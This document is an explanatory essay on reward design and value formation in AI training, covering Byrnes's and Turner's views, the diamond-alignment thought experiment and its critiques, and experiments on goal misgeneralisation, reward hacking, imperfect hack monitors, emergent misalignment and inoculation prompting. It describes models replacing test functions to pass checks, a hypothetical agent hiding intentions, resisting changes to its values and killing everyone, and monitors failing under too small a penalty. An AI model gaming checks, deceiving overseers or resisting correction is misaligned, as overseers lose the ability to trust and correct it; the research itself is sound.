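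He argues that a reward function is a tiny part of a program but has an enormous effect on the result. If we reward a game-playing program for losing instead of winning, it becomes very good at losing. Yet he estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning spends only a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, and he finds a similar imbalance in neuroscience. He wants the new field to look for reward functions that would lead a highly capable agent to care about human welfare for its own sake.

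Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with a penalty for lying. The agent receives it only when someone detects the lie, so in practice it penalizes getting caught. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. He expects such rewards to teach a capable agent that breaking rules is fine as long as nobody finds out. After succeeding at small undetected violations, the agent would gradually learn to attempt larger ones.

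People can refuse to harm others even when nobody would find out. Byrnes imagines a supernatural being who offers him a small benefit in exchange for harming aliens he will never meet, and promises that nobody will ever know. He might accept a slight annoyance to one alien if it prevented 100,000 cases of HIV, but he would never destroy an inhabited planet to get his spouse a bubble tea. On his account, the thought of harming others is itself unpleasant, so the brain penalises the act even if no one else observes it.

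Byrnes proposes that two kinds of reward are responsible. *Sympathy Reward* responds to a person's belief that someone else is happy or suffering, even if that person is far away. *Approval Reward* responds to the thought of how one looks to people one admires. It can operate when nobody is present, and he suggests that this is what we sometimes call pride.

Both require the brain to reward thoughts, and Byrnes uses the example of a spider to explain how this could work. The genome can build a circuit that detects a large spider in view, but it can't directly detect one hidden nearby. If only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, a person would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. He suggests that the brain also has a predictor that learns which thoughts go with spiders and triggers the unpleasant signal in response to them, so the signal continues while the spider is out of sight.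 A similar predictor could respond to thoughts of an absent friend in pain.

Byrnes and Turner disagree about what happens as training continues. Turner expects an agent's early values to resist change once it understands the training process. Byrnes expects continued learning to fit the agent's desires more and more closely to the reward function, including its mistakes, which he calls over-sculpting. Ending training early can cause the opposite problem, under-sculpting, where the agent's desires depend on the order of its experiences and may extend to new situations in unintended ways. Byrnes thinks stopping at a fixed time is too crude, and says he has no elegant solution.

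### From brains to machines

Byrnes's account of social instincts is a hypothesis. He says it needs much more experimental data, including maps of the brain's connections. He also says neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain uses reinforcement learning at all. Part of that dispute is about how broadly to define the term.

Even if Byrnes is right about the brain, other causes may explain much of the result. He compares a person who learns to drive within a week with self-driving cars that took experts many years to develop. Readers of his post replied that the person also benefits from evolution, years of everyday experience, and roads that people have redesigned for human drivers over more than a century. The same doubt applies to compassion, because children grow up among people they depend on. A reward function copied from the brain might work differently in a machine without that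 upbringing.

Copying it would also be technically difficult, because rewarding sympathetic thoughts requires a way to identify them inside a learned network. Any errors in that method would become errors in the reward, and training could then favour thoughts that the method wrongly identifies as sympathetic.

The comparison with current language models is even looser. These models learn from human text before reinforcement learning begins, whereas Byrnes directs his warning mainly at future agents that would get most of their abilities from rewards. One reader argued that the questions still overlap, because reinforcement learning selects among behaviours a language model has already learned, and developers increasingly use a second model to turn written principles into rewards. Turner wrote in *Reward is not the optimization target* that he had not yet tried to analyse what changes when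 reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model.

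## A worked proposal: training an agent to value diamonds

A few months after *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner described a complete schedule for an agent that starts from a pretrained network. He did so in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a thought experiment about an AI system that makes lots of diamonds. He wrote it after someone remarked that he was far more specific when criticising outer and inner alignment than when considering alternatives. Diamonds avoid the complexity of human values, so the only question is whether a schedule can instil the value, and the story counts as a success even if the AI kills everyone.

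Turner is content with an AI that values diamonds strongly among other things. It doesn't have to make as many diamonds as possible, and he thinks an agent that maximises one simple quantity would be extremely hard to produce. He made up many of the details and expects a lot of them to be wrong. He also thinks language models are a likelier route to general AI than the robot in his story. Nobody has trained this robot, so the proposal is supported only by his reasoning.

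### A training story

The post uses Evan Hubinger's *training story* format. The *training goal* describes the agent the designer wants, and the *training rationale* gives reasons to expect a particular training process to produce that agent. The format suits a designer who judges a reward schedule by the values it produces, because the rationale has to connect each reward to a change in the agent. Critics can then dispute one connection without rejecting the rest.

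Turner's training goal is an AI that makes lots of diamonds and protects future diamond production from AI systems that don't value diamonds. His rationale relies on shard theory, according to which an agent's values are many separate influences, or *shards*, each active only in some situations. For example, a person might want pretzels only when a bag of them is nearby. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Quintin Pope, contrasts "a mishmash of contextually activated desires" with the ruthless pursuit of a single goal.

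The story has six stages:

| Stage | What earns reward | What the agent should learn | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and imitation | Nothing | What a diamond is, and how to move around | Networks form roughly the same concept of a diamond as people |
| Approach | Moving towards a visible diamond | "If a diamond is near, approach it" | Updates attach the behaviour to a concept the network already has |
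| Substitutes | The same, with penalties for approaching other things | To respond to diamonds and not to gems or shiny objects | The agent can't yet game its training |
| Lotteries | Choosing the gamble that gives more diamonds on average | To want more diamonds | The preference extends beyond the lotteries |
| Harder tasks | Finishing a task that ends at a diamond | Skills and plans that serve the diamond value | The diamond value grows more than its rivals |
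| Self-protection | The same, but the agent controls the effect | To keep valuing diamonds | Diamonds matter most to the agent when it starts to reflect |

### Forming the value

Training starts with self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting parts of its data. The network then imitates recordings of people acting in a simulation, and engineers transfer the result to a physical robot. Both sets of data contain more diamonds than usual, and some recordings show people walking to diamonds because they want them. Turner relies on the *natural abstractions hypothesis*, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. One critic of the post thought Turner vastly overestimated how natural the concept of a diamond is.

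Next, the robot earns a reward whenever it approaches a diamond it can see. It already does this some of the time because of the imitation stage, so it doesn't have to find the reward by chance. Turner expects the easiest change to the network to be linking its existing concept of diamonds to its existing ability to walk up to objects. He also suggests putting a "diamond" label under the gem, so that the concept is more active when the reward arrives.

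The same rewards would fit "approach gems" or "approach shiny objects". The designer therefore replaces the diamond with other objects and penalises the robot for approaching them. Turner's examples include a sapphire, five chairs and a white shiny object that isn't a diamond. He imagines between 50 and 1,000 trials. If the designer had tools for reading the network's internal activity, they could keep changing the scenes until only the diamond concept separates the rewarded approaches from the penalised ones.

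This has to happen early, because an agent that understood its training could avoid sapphires just to stop the designers from changing it, while still caring about everything shiny. Turner argues that the robot can't do this yet because it hasn't learned to plan over many steps and doesn't know that it is in training. Its reactions are more like reflexes, so the updates change what it actually tends to approach.

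Turner thinks this approach also means the designer doesn't have to define a diamond, including how pure a stone must be and which arrangements of atoms count. The more strongly the network detects a nearby diamond, the more strongly the robot approaches, so typical diamonds attract it most. If the same concept of a diamond still guides the agent when it is more capable, the agent will make typical diamonds.

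### Wanting more diamonds and learning to think

An agent that likes diamonds might be satisfied with one. Turner expects training to work against this, because more aggressive ways of reaching diamonds earn rewards more often. He also adds lotteries, in which the agent chooses between two certain diamonds, which earns a negative reward, and a 50% chance of five diamonds (2.5 on average), which earns a positive reward. Turner acknowledges that the lesson may carry over only to similar decisions, and that it might also give the agent some interest in reward itself.

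The agent then moves on to tasks that require thought, such as solving increasingly difficult mazes and playing chess against increasingly strong opponents. Because every task ends with a diamond and a reward, Turner expects training to strengthen the diamond value more overall than the skills for any one task. This depends on the agent having the diamond in mind from the start. If it solves mazes out of habit and is surprised to find a diamond at the end, the reward may mostly strengthen the habit.

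As the agent learns more about the world, it could replace its concept of a diamond with a stranger one. Turner thinks the original concept will survive because it already leads to reward, so a replacement would improve little. One reader suspected that only the agent's own wish to keep the concept would prevent the change.

Turner expects the agent to form other values as well. Power is useful in many tasks, so the agent comes to want power for its own sake. It also develops weaker interests in games, reward and human approval. By the time it could steal diamonds from its designers, it knows that stealing them would be unwise, so it waits for a better opportunity.

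One comment questioned whether the order of training would matter this much. Each update changes a very large network only slightly, and such a network may approximate ideal statistical inference, which keeps every hypothesis that fits the data. If so, a diamond value learned early would have no lasting advantage. The commenter was unsure about this, since larger networks usually also train on more data, but thought it would be too convenient if the quirks of real training were exactly what designers need.

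Turner replied, as he does elsewhere, that an agent receives rewards only for what it tries, and added that being too good to be true doesn't make a plan fail. He explains how early habits could shape what the agent learns later, but doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a very large network.

### Protecting the value

Eventually the agent understands its own training and rejects plans that would change what it cares about, as the rubbish-collecting robot does when it avoids its reward button. It can test updates on an isolated copy of itself, go back to an earlier saved version or briefly set its learning rate to zero.

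The agent also has to reconcile its own values. For example, it might go to look at a nearby diamond and miss a brief chance to acquire 100 others elsewhere. If it acquired the 100 first, it could still look at the nearby one afterwards, so a common plan serves both values better. Turner calls this kind of agreement a *values handshake*. The agent has killed everyone by this point in the story, so it can take its time. It ends up with a stable set of preferences and makes a great many diamonds.

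Turner argues that an agent that understands itself won't look for flaws in its own concept of a diamond, though critics might expect it to, because it can predict that the search won't lead to diamonds. Similarly, a person who wants to spend time with friends doesn't look for a way to be fooled into thinking they have. As an example of such a flaw, Turner imagines a concept that happens to respond very strongly to plans for diamond-shaped formations of bacteria on the third Tuesday of the year. One reader asked how looking for flaws differs from thinking very hard about a decision, since a search through enough plans will eventually find one that appeals for the wrong reasons. Turner was confident that they differ and tried to explain how in later posts.

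Turner acknowledges other ways this stage could fail. A robot that discovers it is really running on a server farm might lose its clear sense of being "near" a diamond. The agent might also give in to an experience that it knows will change its values, as Turner says he has sometimes done with web pages. He thinks that researchers could test the early stages on existing models but that the later stages need a better theory of how values form.

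### The dispute over label errors

The longest argument in the comments on *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* began with John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. He thought most of the story was basically right, but that it had a fatal flaw. Turner had originally written that the presence of a diamond perfectly separates the approaches that earn a reward from those that earn a penalty. This holds only if the overseers never make mistakes. Wentworth expected the agent to learn how the overseers actually assign labels, because that predicts the reward even when they are wrong about the diamond.

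Pope disagreed, pointing out that people have to read neuroscience to learn that they have reward circuits. He argued that it is also very hard for networks to infer distant causes like these, and that they tend to memorise exceptions to a simple rule instead of learning a more complex one.

Wentworth partly accepted this, but replied that the agent only has to pick up a simple pattern in the mistakes, not understand the whole labelling process. He gave the example of an earlier system, trained on human feedback, that learned to hold a gripper in front of a ball so that the gripper seemed to be grasping it.

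Pope agreed that something like this happens, but he expected the agent to acquire many overlapping values, each based on a slightly different idea of a diamond. If the overseers think of diamonds as jewellery, for example, the agent might prefer polished stones to large rough slabs. Wentworth didn't see why many values would help. If they vote, he expected the ones that best predict the reward to gain weight exponentially. If each can veto a plan, at least one still has to be exactly right. Otherwise some plan could probably exploit the errors in all of them at once.

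Turner objected to treating perfect labels as the standard. He wanted a schedule that would lead the agent to value diamonds, and he doubted that his own was the best one, even if the overseers followed it perfectly. He asked Wentworth to explain how mistakes would change what the agent learns.

Turner expected the agent to value diamonds gradually less as the overseer made more mistakes, although a very weak value might never influence its plans. He suggested an overseer who rewards 99% of approaches to cut gems but only 90% of approaches to uncut ones, and asked whether this would cause anything worse than a mild preference for cut gems.

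Wentworth pointed out that this overseer's only mistake is failing to reward something good. He was worried about overseers who reward something bad, such as approaching a convincing fake. The agent might already have a concept that covers both diamonds and good fakes, since people use them in similar jewellery. Overseers can penalise only the fakes they recognise.

Wentworth's objection still applies under Turner's standard, because it amounts to the claim that some labelling errors instil the wrong values in an agent.

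### A thousand labels

Suppose an overseer labels 1,000 events. Of these, 500 involve a diamond, 50 involve a piece of glass that looks like a diamond in dim light, and 450 involve things that look nothing like a diamond. The agent gets a reward of 1 for approaching an object if the overseer labels it a diamond, and −1 otherwise. The overseer gets 50 labels wrong, either at random or by mistaking every piece of glass for a diamond.

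We can compare how many labels fit the rule "diamond" and how many fit the rule "looks like a diamond". We can also calculate the first policy-gradient update for a very simple agent. One number represents its attraction to diamonds, and another its attraction to anything that looks like a diamond. If x is the sum of whichever numbers apply to an object, the agent approaches that object with probability

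eˣ / (1 + eˣ)

Both numbers start at 0, so it approaches everything half the time. The last two columns show the expected increase in each number, summed over all 1,000 events with a learning rate of 1:

| Errors | Labels that fit "diamond" | Labels that fit "looks like a diamond" | Push towards diamonds | Push towards lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 950 | 125 | 112.5 |
| 50 at random | 950 | about 905 | 112.5 | about 101 |
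| All 50 pieces of glass | 950 | 1,000 | 125 | 137.5 |

Random labelling errors reduce both updates by a tenth but don't change their ratio. No simple alternative fits the labels better than "diamond", so a network could only fit them better by memorising individual mistakes. If instead the errors all involve glass in dim light, "looks like a diamond" fits every label and receives the larger update.

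The labels then favour the wrong rule, but an agent trained by gradient learning may not follow only that rule. In this example, the attraction to real diamonds grows too, and nothing in the data reduces it. The agent acquires both values, as Pope expected, but it also approaches convincing glass, as Wentworth feared. The calculation doesn't determine whether the agent would choose one diamond or ten good fakes.

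A statistician comparing the two rules would reach a much stronger conclusion. If each rule allows for a 5% error rate, every rewarded piece of glass multiplies the odds in favour of "looks like a diamond" by 19, so 50 pieces multiply them by about 10⁶⁴. Wentworth's exponential weighting resembles this calculation, but a policy gradient adjusts both attractions at once instead of choosing between complete rules.

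The result also depends on which rule is easier for a real network to learn. Turner emphasised that the robot already has a concept of diamonds but has never seen the overseers' labelling. Wentworth replied that the robot still has to combine "diamond" with other concepts, such as approaching or producing, and that a pattern in the errors might be just as simple. The table is also based on an agent that approaches everything equally often, whereas an agent that already ignores glass would never receive the mistaken rewards.

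The pattern of errors matters even when the overseer only withholds rewards. If the overseer never rewarded approaching an uncut diamond, the concept "cut diamond" would fit every label. With Turner's figures, that concept would fit badly because the agent still earns a reward for 90% of its approaches to uncut diamonds. Even so, an agent that cares only about cut diamonds would be much closer to the training goal than one that fills the world with glass.

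### How the argument ended

Turner didn't think the fakes were very dangerous. The agent would also earn many rewards in video games and text adventures that involve collecting diamonds, and he expected most of these to do little to strengthen a value based on appearance. But he became slightly more worried about errors, and said he would think more about whether Wentworth's argument could be made to work. He also accepted that he could use the ideas of outer and inner alignment more.

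He agreed that designers may need to be quite careful about rewards in the situations the agent actually encounters, but he still saw no need for an evaluator that no plan can fool.

Wentworth said his argument didn't depend on exponential growth. An agent could also come to care about the overseers' labels because it trained for a long time on varied data, or because the value that fits best takes over. He thought the main disagreement was whether a few values or many would control each decision, though he still didn't see why this mattered.

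Turner's intuition was that more interests at a bargaining table make it more likely that some are the right ones. He added that people who like coffee and people who don't can live together without becoming enemies. Wentworth replied that most coffee drinkers don't want to fill the universe with coffee, so their preference creates little conflict. He also cited an argument that removing a single human value, boredom, would lead to a dystopia. Turner answered the point about coffee but left most of the rest of Wentworth's reply for later, and the two didn't reach agreement.

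Another reader suggested that the outcome depends on what the agent learns first. Its values will drift if it discovers how to exploit the labelling errors before it wants to preserve its diamond value, but it will leave the errors alone if it already wants to preserve that value. Wentworth thought the argument was valid, but expected the agent to learn the errors first because controlling one's own training is an advanced skill. Another commenter expected the opposite, since an agent benefits early on from predicting its own behaviour and has little information about how its overseers assign labels.

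### Approaching diamonds and making them

Wentworth also noticed that arguably nothing in the schedule rewards the agent for making diamonds. It earns rewards for approaching diamonds, choosing between offers of diamonds and finishing tasks that end near one. It might therefore want to be close to many diamonds and never consider creating more. It might even dislike diamonds that are far away. Wentworth proposed rewarding the agent for causing more diamonds to exist, or for the total amount of diamond in its environment.

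Turner agreed that designers could add diamond-making to the tasks, but he thought the agent would probably learn to value it anyway. He expected a desire for diamonds to extend to new ways of getting them. He compared this to his own wish to see humanity build Dyson swarms, vast collections of structures around a star, although nobody has ever rewarded him for building one.

The comparison shows that values can extend beyond the rewarded behaviour, but it doesn't show that this extension is likely. A person's enthusiasm for Dyson swarms draws on many other interests, and most people don't share it. The objection is stronger against this schedule than against the general approach, because the schedule could easily be changed to reward production directly. Turner accepted that designers should ask whether they are directly rewarding the behaviour they want the values to produce. He still rejected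 asking what would happen if the agent maximised its reward, which is how Wentworth found the problem.

### Soares's criticisms

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) criticised the proposal in a separate post. He doubted that the training would produce a generally intelligent agent. He argued that a robot that trains only on diamonds never really learns to think, while one that also trains on harder tasks will develop goals related to those tasks, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently.

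Turner replied that his schedule already includes harder tasks, and that he doesn't mind if the agent also values understanding the world. He suggested that reinforcement learning could combine the skills the agent had copied from people and make it better than any of those people. Simple statistical formulas can similarly outperform experts by weighing the same information more consistently.

Soares also expected the agent to value things that merely accompany diamonds, such as glitter, stylish cuts or being close to a diamond. Turner called this one of his main worries, but asked why these values would replace the diamond value instead of existing alongside it. He thought fairly simple changes to training would probably be enough to form the right value.

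They also disagreed about the purpose of the exercise. MIRI researchers had posed the challenge of building an AI that definitely maximises diamonds, hoping to learn how to direct an intelligent system towards any goal. Soares thought training a robot around diamonds and hoping some of the value survived would teach very little about this, even if it worked. Turner replied that he had never claimed to solve MIRI's problem, which he considers a poor choice. He compared his proposal to the advice to use deep learning for computer vision, which is useful even though it doesn't explain how the trained network works.

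Soares's most difficult objection is that an agent's final values depend heavily on how it resolves conflicts between its earlier ones, and that the strongest feeling doesn't always win. For example, someone might greatly enjoy mocking a rival group but feel slightly uneasy about it, and after enough thought side with the unease. Similarly, an agent with a strong diamond value and many other values might reflect and settle on something that isn't diamonds.

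Turner answered that an agent that decides mainly by counting diamonds won't adopt values that lead to fewer of them. He thinks a value is most likely to disappear if it directly conflicts with other powerful ones, as mocking rivals conflicts with kindness. But he agreed that reflection is sensitive in some ways and the problem needs much more work, such as a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

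Turner's answer assumes that a desire for diamonds already controls the agent's decisions when it begins to reflect. One commenter thought other values would have an advantage at that point, because the parts of the agent that plan and reason would do the reflecting. Interests tied to those parts, such as science or power, might survive better than an attraction to diamonds. The agent could treat that attraction the way a person treats an urge to eat ice cream, planning around it without adopting it as a principle.

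Another commenter suggested training the agent to reflect and rewarding it when it concludes that it wants more diamonds. But by then the agent would have begun to understand its training, so it could reach the approved conclusion just to protect some other value. Turner hoped to avoid this kind of deception by forming the diamond value early.

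## Experiments in which accurate rewards and intended values come apart

Turner's diamond robot is a thought experiment, but researchers have trained game-playing agents and language models on rewards they could check. We can sort the results by asking whether the rewards were accurate and whether the intended behaviour carried over to new situations. In several experiments the two answers differ, so accurate labelling is not enough to instil the intended values.

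### Accurate rewards in games

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave agents a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They picked it up only somewhat more often than they would have by accident.

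The rewards had been right in every training episode. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often, although the reward function had not changed.

Small amounts of variety don't always help this much. In a maze game, an agent trained with cheese in the top right corner learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner, and the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

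In another maze, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. In the test, it could go to a yellow gem or a red diagonal line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Nothing in training had indicated whether the colour or the shape mattered, so the preference for colour came from the network's own tendencies.

An agent can also learn to pursue a means as an end, even if the means is never rewarded. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

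It can be hard to say what even a single agent has learned. The CoinRun agents learned both a policy and an estimate of future reward. The estimate was highest at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked straight through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place where its estimate was highest. Apparently the policy was to move right, while the estimate was based on reaching the wall.

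Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind collected further examples in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). One agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and during training a partner showed it the right order. When the researchers substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed it and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe its rewards. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Shah and colleagues count only the first result as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

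In a second example, an agent received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could pick up shields for protection, but they earned no reward. An agent trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around during training. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

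In a third example, which involved no reward, Shah and colleagues showed the language model Gopher ten worked arithmetic problems with two unknown quantities, each including questions to the user about both values. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher output a question about the value of 6.

Researchers have since looked for remedies other than more varied training. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning, without any reward information, in levels where the coin had moved, and reports that it generalised to the coin. Like more varied training, this method requires access to the new situations, and a designer can't include situations in training that they don't anticipate.

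### Perfect labels for honest answers

The CoinRun agents failed in levels that differed from their training levels. In 2025, researchers looked for a failure without such a difference between training and testing. Turner had suggested to them that a model might generalise badly even if every outcome had a perfect label, and they tested this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model.

The tasks were short programming problems. Each prompt included several test cases, at least one of which was wrong. For example, a test might claim that the smallest of 10, 20 and 0 is 20. To pass every test, a program has to treat the faulty case as an exception, and the researchers counted any such program as a hack. They made the training data in four steps:

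1. GPT-4o-mini answered the problems under an instruction to pass the tests, even if this meant writing special cases. It hacked in 28% of its answers.
2. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem and selected ones that a language model judged to be honest.
3. They filtered out any remaining hacks and checked the data by hand. This left 146 examples.
4. They deleted the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers, including its written reasoning, as if it had received only the problem.

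The comparison model trained on honest answers with the instruction left in. The researchers then tested both models on held-out problems of the same kind. The comparison model hacked less than before training, but the model trained with the instruction deleted, which had also seen no hacks in training, hacked significantly more.

The model's reasoning may explain this result. In half of the reasoning traces, the model mentioned the test cases. It stated an intention to pass them in 32% and pointed out that a test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it noticed that the expected minimum was incorrect, considered adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote an ordinary function that returned the minimum. The final answer was honest, but training also made the model more likely to consider the hack when nobody had asked for one.

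The same data had different effects on other OpenAI models. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with. One reader of the results had suggested that the starting rate would matter. Some invented numbers show how it could:

| | Considers hacking | Hacks after considering it | Hacks overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare hacker, before training | 10% | 50% | 5% |
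| Rare hacker, after training | 40% | 30% | 12% |
| Frequent hacker, before training | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Frequent hacker, after training | 70% | 50% | 35% |

In both cases, training makes the model less likely to go through with a hack. The first model hacks more overall only because it considers hacking four times as often.

### Objections to the perfect-labels result

Some readers doubted that the labels were perfect, since a language model judge had assigned them. The researchers replied that they had read many of the 146 answers themselves and searched for suspicious words, and had found two or three hacks that the judge missed. They had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, which needed no judge.

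Another reader suspected that the filter might have removed the problems where hacking came easily. The remaining answers would then be to problems where hacking was difficult, and talking about hacking would be about the closest a model could come to doing it. The researchers replied that, with ten samples per problem, they could often find an honest answer even to problems with high rates of hacking. The reader asked whether they had kept every honest answer or only one per problem, because keeping them all would not resolve the objection.

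Readers also disagreed about whether the result was surprising. Engineers already train models on answers produced under a helpful prompt, so that the models behave as if the prompt were present. The researchers agreed that they had used a variant of this technique, but they were surprised that it worked after they had removed every answer in which the model did what the prompt encouraged.

They also reported that training on honest answers without the instruction to hack produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks. One reader reasonably called this comparison misleading, because the ordinary training kept the instruction. A model that sees hacks only when asked for them may learn to hack only when asked, so the comparison probably understates how much training on hacks can increase hacking.

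The most important missing test is to train on the programs alone, without the reasoning. Several readers asked for this, and the researchers agreed it would be valuable. If the effect disappeared, the written reasoning would be responsible. Some of the effect might remain in GPT-4o-mini, because models can pick up traits from text generated by the same model even when its content seems unrelated. But this kind of transfer can't be the whole explanation, since the data led to more hacking than standard training in every model tested.

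Turner regarded the result as a success for his view that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. A reader distinguished two claims. The experiment supports the first, that training on a line of written reasoning makes that reasoning more common. It doesn't test whether training strengthens whatever internal computation produced an answer, and in 2022 Turner had already withdrawn that as a general claim about policy gradients.

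The result also has limited bearing on ordinary reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the honest answers pushes the network in much the same direction as a REINFORCE update that gives 1 to honest answers and 0 to hacks. But an ordinary update uses the same prompt that produced the answer, and the comparison model, which was trained that way, improved. Accurate outcome labels caused harm only when the researchers changed the prompt. They said this is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

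### A benchmark of ways to stop hacking

*Steering RL Training* used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on programming problems from the website LeetCode. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the answer, but not that the model could replace this function with its own. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. It found the loophole after about 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end it hacked in 79% of its answers. In another 14%, it solved the problem correctly but replaced the function anyway.

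The benchmark then added monitors that flagged hacks in training. A *penalty* subtracted the value of a correct answer from the reward for any flagged answer. *Screening* excluded flagged answers from the update altogether. One monitor always knew the truth, and others made random errors. A *probe* looked for signs of hacking in the network's internal activity, and another language model acted as a judge. The benchmark repeated each arrangement three times:

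| Monitor | Method | Hacking after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 79% |
| Always right | Penalty | About 0% |
| Always right | Screening | 0.9% |
| Right 90% of the time, with random errors | Penalty | 15% on average, with one run learning to hack |
| Probe, right about 80% of the time | Penalty | 0% |
| Probe | Screening | One run learned to hack |
| Language model, right about half the time | Screening | Two of three runs learned to hack |

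Perfect screening resembles the perfect-labels experiment because no hack contributed to an update. Hacking still gradually increased in some runs. Screening let through correct answers that also replaced the test function, so the model kept being rewarded for replacing it and did so more often, sometimes without solving the problem. A penalty worked better because it gave hacks a lower reward than other answers instead of only excluding them from updates.

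With either method, the models trained with a perfect monitor solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole. *Steering RL Training* doesn't explain this, but suggests that habits resembling hacking may limit a model's performance even when there is no loophole to exploit.

The 90% accurate monitor failed in one run because the penalty was too small. Suppose a passing program earns a reward of 1, a flag subtracts 1, and the monitor misjudges a random tenth of all answers. On a problem that the model can't solve, a hack earns 1 but gets flagged nine times out of ten, for an average of 0.1. An honest failure earns nothing and still gets flagged one time in ten, for an average of −0.1. Hacking therefore earns a higher average reward whenever the penalty is below 1.25.

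The probe did better as a penalty despite making more errors. It may have detected early signs of hacking, though with only three runs per arrangement, the difference could also be due to chance. In Turner's dispute with Wentworth, too, the number of labelling errors mattered less than which cases were mislabelled. The language-model judge was wrong about half the time, but it caught roughly 85–95% of hacks, and a penalty based on it still gave some protection. However, the penalty also applied to many programs that were not hacks, and the model learned less about programming.

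Monitors can also lose accuracy during training. In runs where the model learned to hack, their accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points from start to end. In one run, the answers grew unusually long, and the judge was worse at spotting hacks in long answers.

### When rewarded hacking spreads, and when it doesn't

The Qwen model learned the behaviour that the faulty rewards reinforced. A larger worry is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as reward hacking, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations too, for example by being hostile to humans.

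In November 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported that this had happened in the programming environments the company uses to train its models. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, along with their March 2026 attempt to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic gave models information about several hacks, either in prompts or by training them on invented documents such as articles and blog posts. The models then learned to hack during reinforcement learning and later behaved badly in unrelated tests, including tests for sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

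According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic also found three measures that could make the same rewards do much less harm: preventing the hacks, adding varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*. In inoculation prompting, the training prompt requests the undesired behaviour or presents it as acceptable, and the designer removes this text before using the model. The model still collects rewards for hacking, but its misconduct spreads less to other situations. The rewards are equally inaccurate with or without the extra text, so the difference must come from what the model learns from them.

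Attempts to reproduce the harm with open models have had mixed results:

| | Anthropic | Golechha and colleagues | Yudelson and Ivanov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude models | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, two sizes of each | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b |
| How models learned about hacks | Prompts or invented documents | Prompts or invented documents | By trial and error |
| Did they learn to hack? | Yes | Usually | Yes |
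| Wider misalignment | Strong and consistent | Inconsistent | Almost none |

Golechha and colleagues used about 70,000 invented documents and three hacks, one of which ended the program before any test could fail. After training on the documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The Olmo models misbehaved in 5.7–12.8% of responses, averaged over several tests. Most of the increase came from one test of whether a model would frame a colleague, where one model misbehaved 65% of the time. Unlike Anthropic, they found that the documents alone raised misalignment in some models before any reinforcement learning, so a designer who looked only at the final model could wrongly blame the rewards.

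Yudelson and Ivanov removed the documents and used a wider range of hackable programming tasks. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before it hacked, and it learned to replace a basic system program with one that always reported success. Both models also hacked more in some unfamiliar tasks, but their scores on tests of broader misalignment stayed about the same as before training.

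They then tried to cause misalignment by telling the models that hacking was evil while continuing to reward it. Hacking dipped and then recovered, and about 50 further training steps made almost no difference to the results of the misalignment tests.

Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks instead of a general drive for reward. In a maze task, a model could have searched the files for the rule that determined its reward. It exploited the rule the few times it found it, but often it didn't look very hard. Both models became misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on examples of bad behaviour, so they weren't immune to emergent misalignment. Weaker training, less realistic tasks or the absence of the invented documents may explain the difference from Anthropic's result. Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time.

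### How inoculation prompting works

Two papers from October 2025 studied inoculation in supervised fine-tuning, where the model copies given answers and receives no rewards. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picks up both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals.

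Tan and colleagues then used three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: one of insecure code, one of reward hacks, and one of merely odd tastes in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the wider misalignment in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviours, such as writing insecure code, because the prompt described malice in general rather than those specific behaviours.

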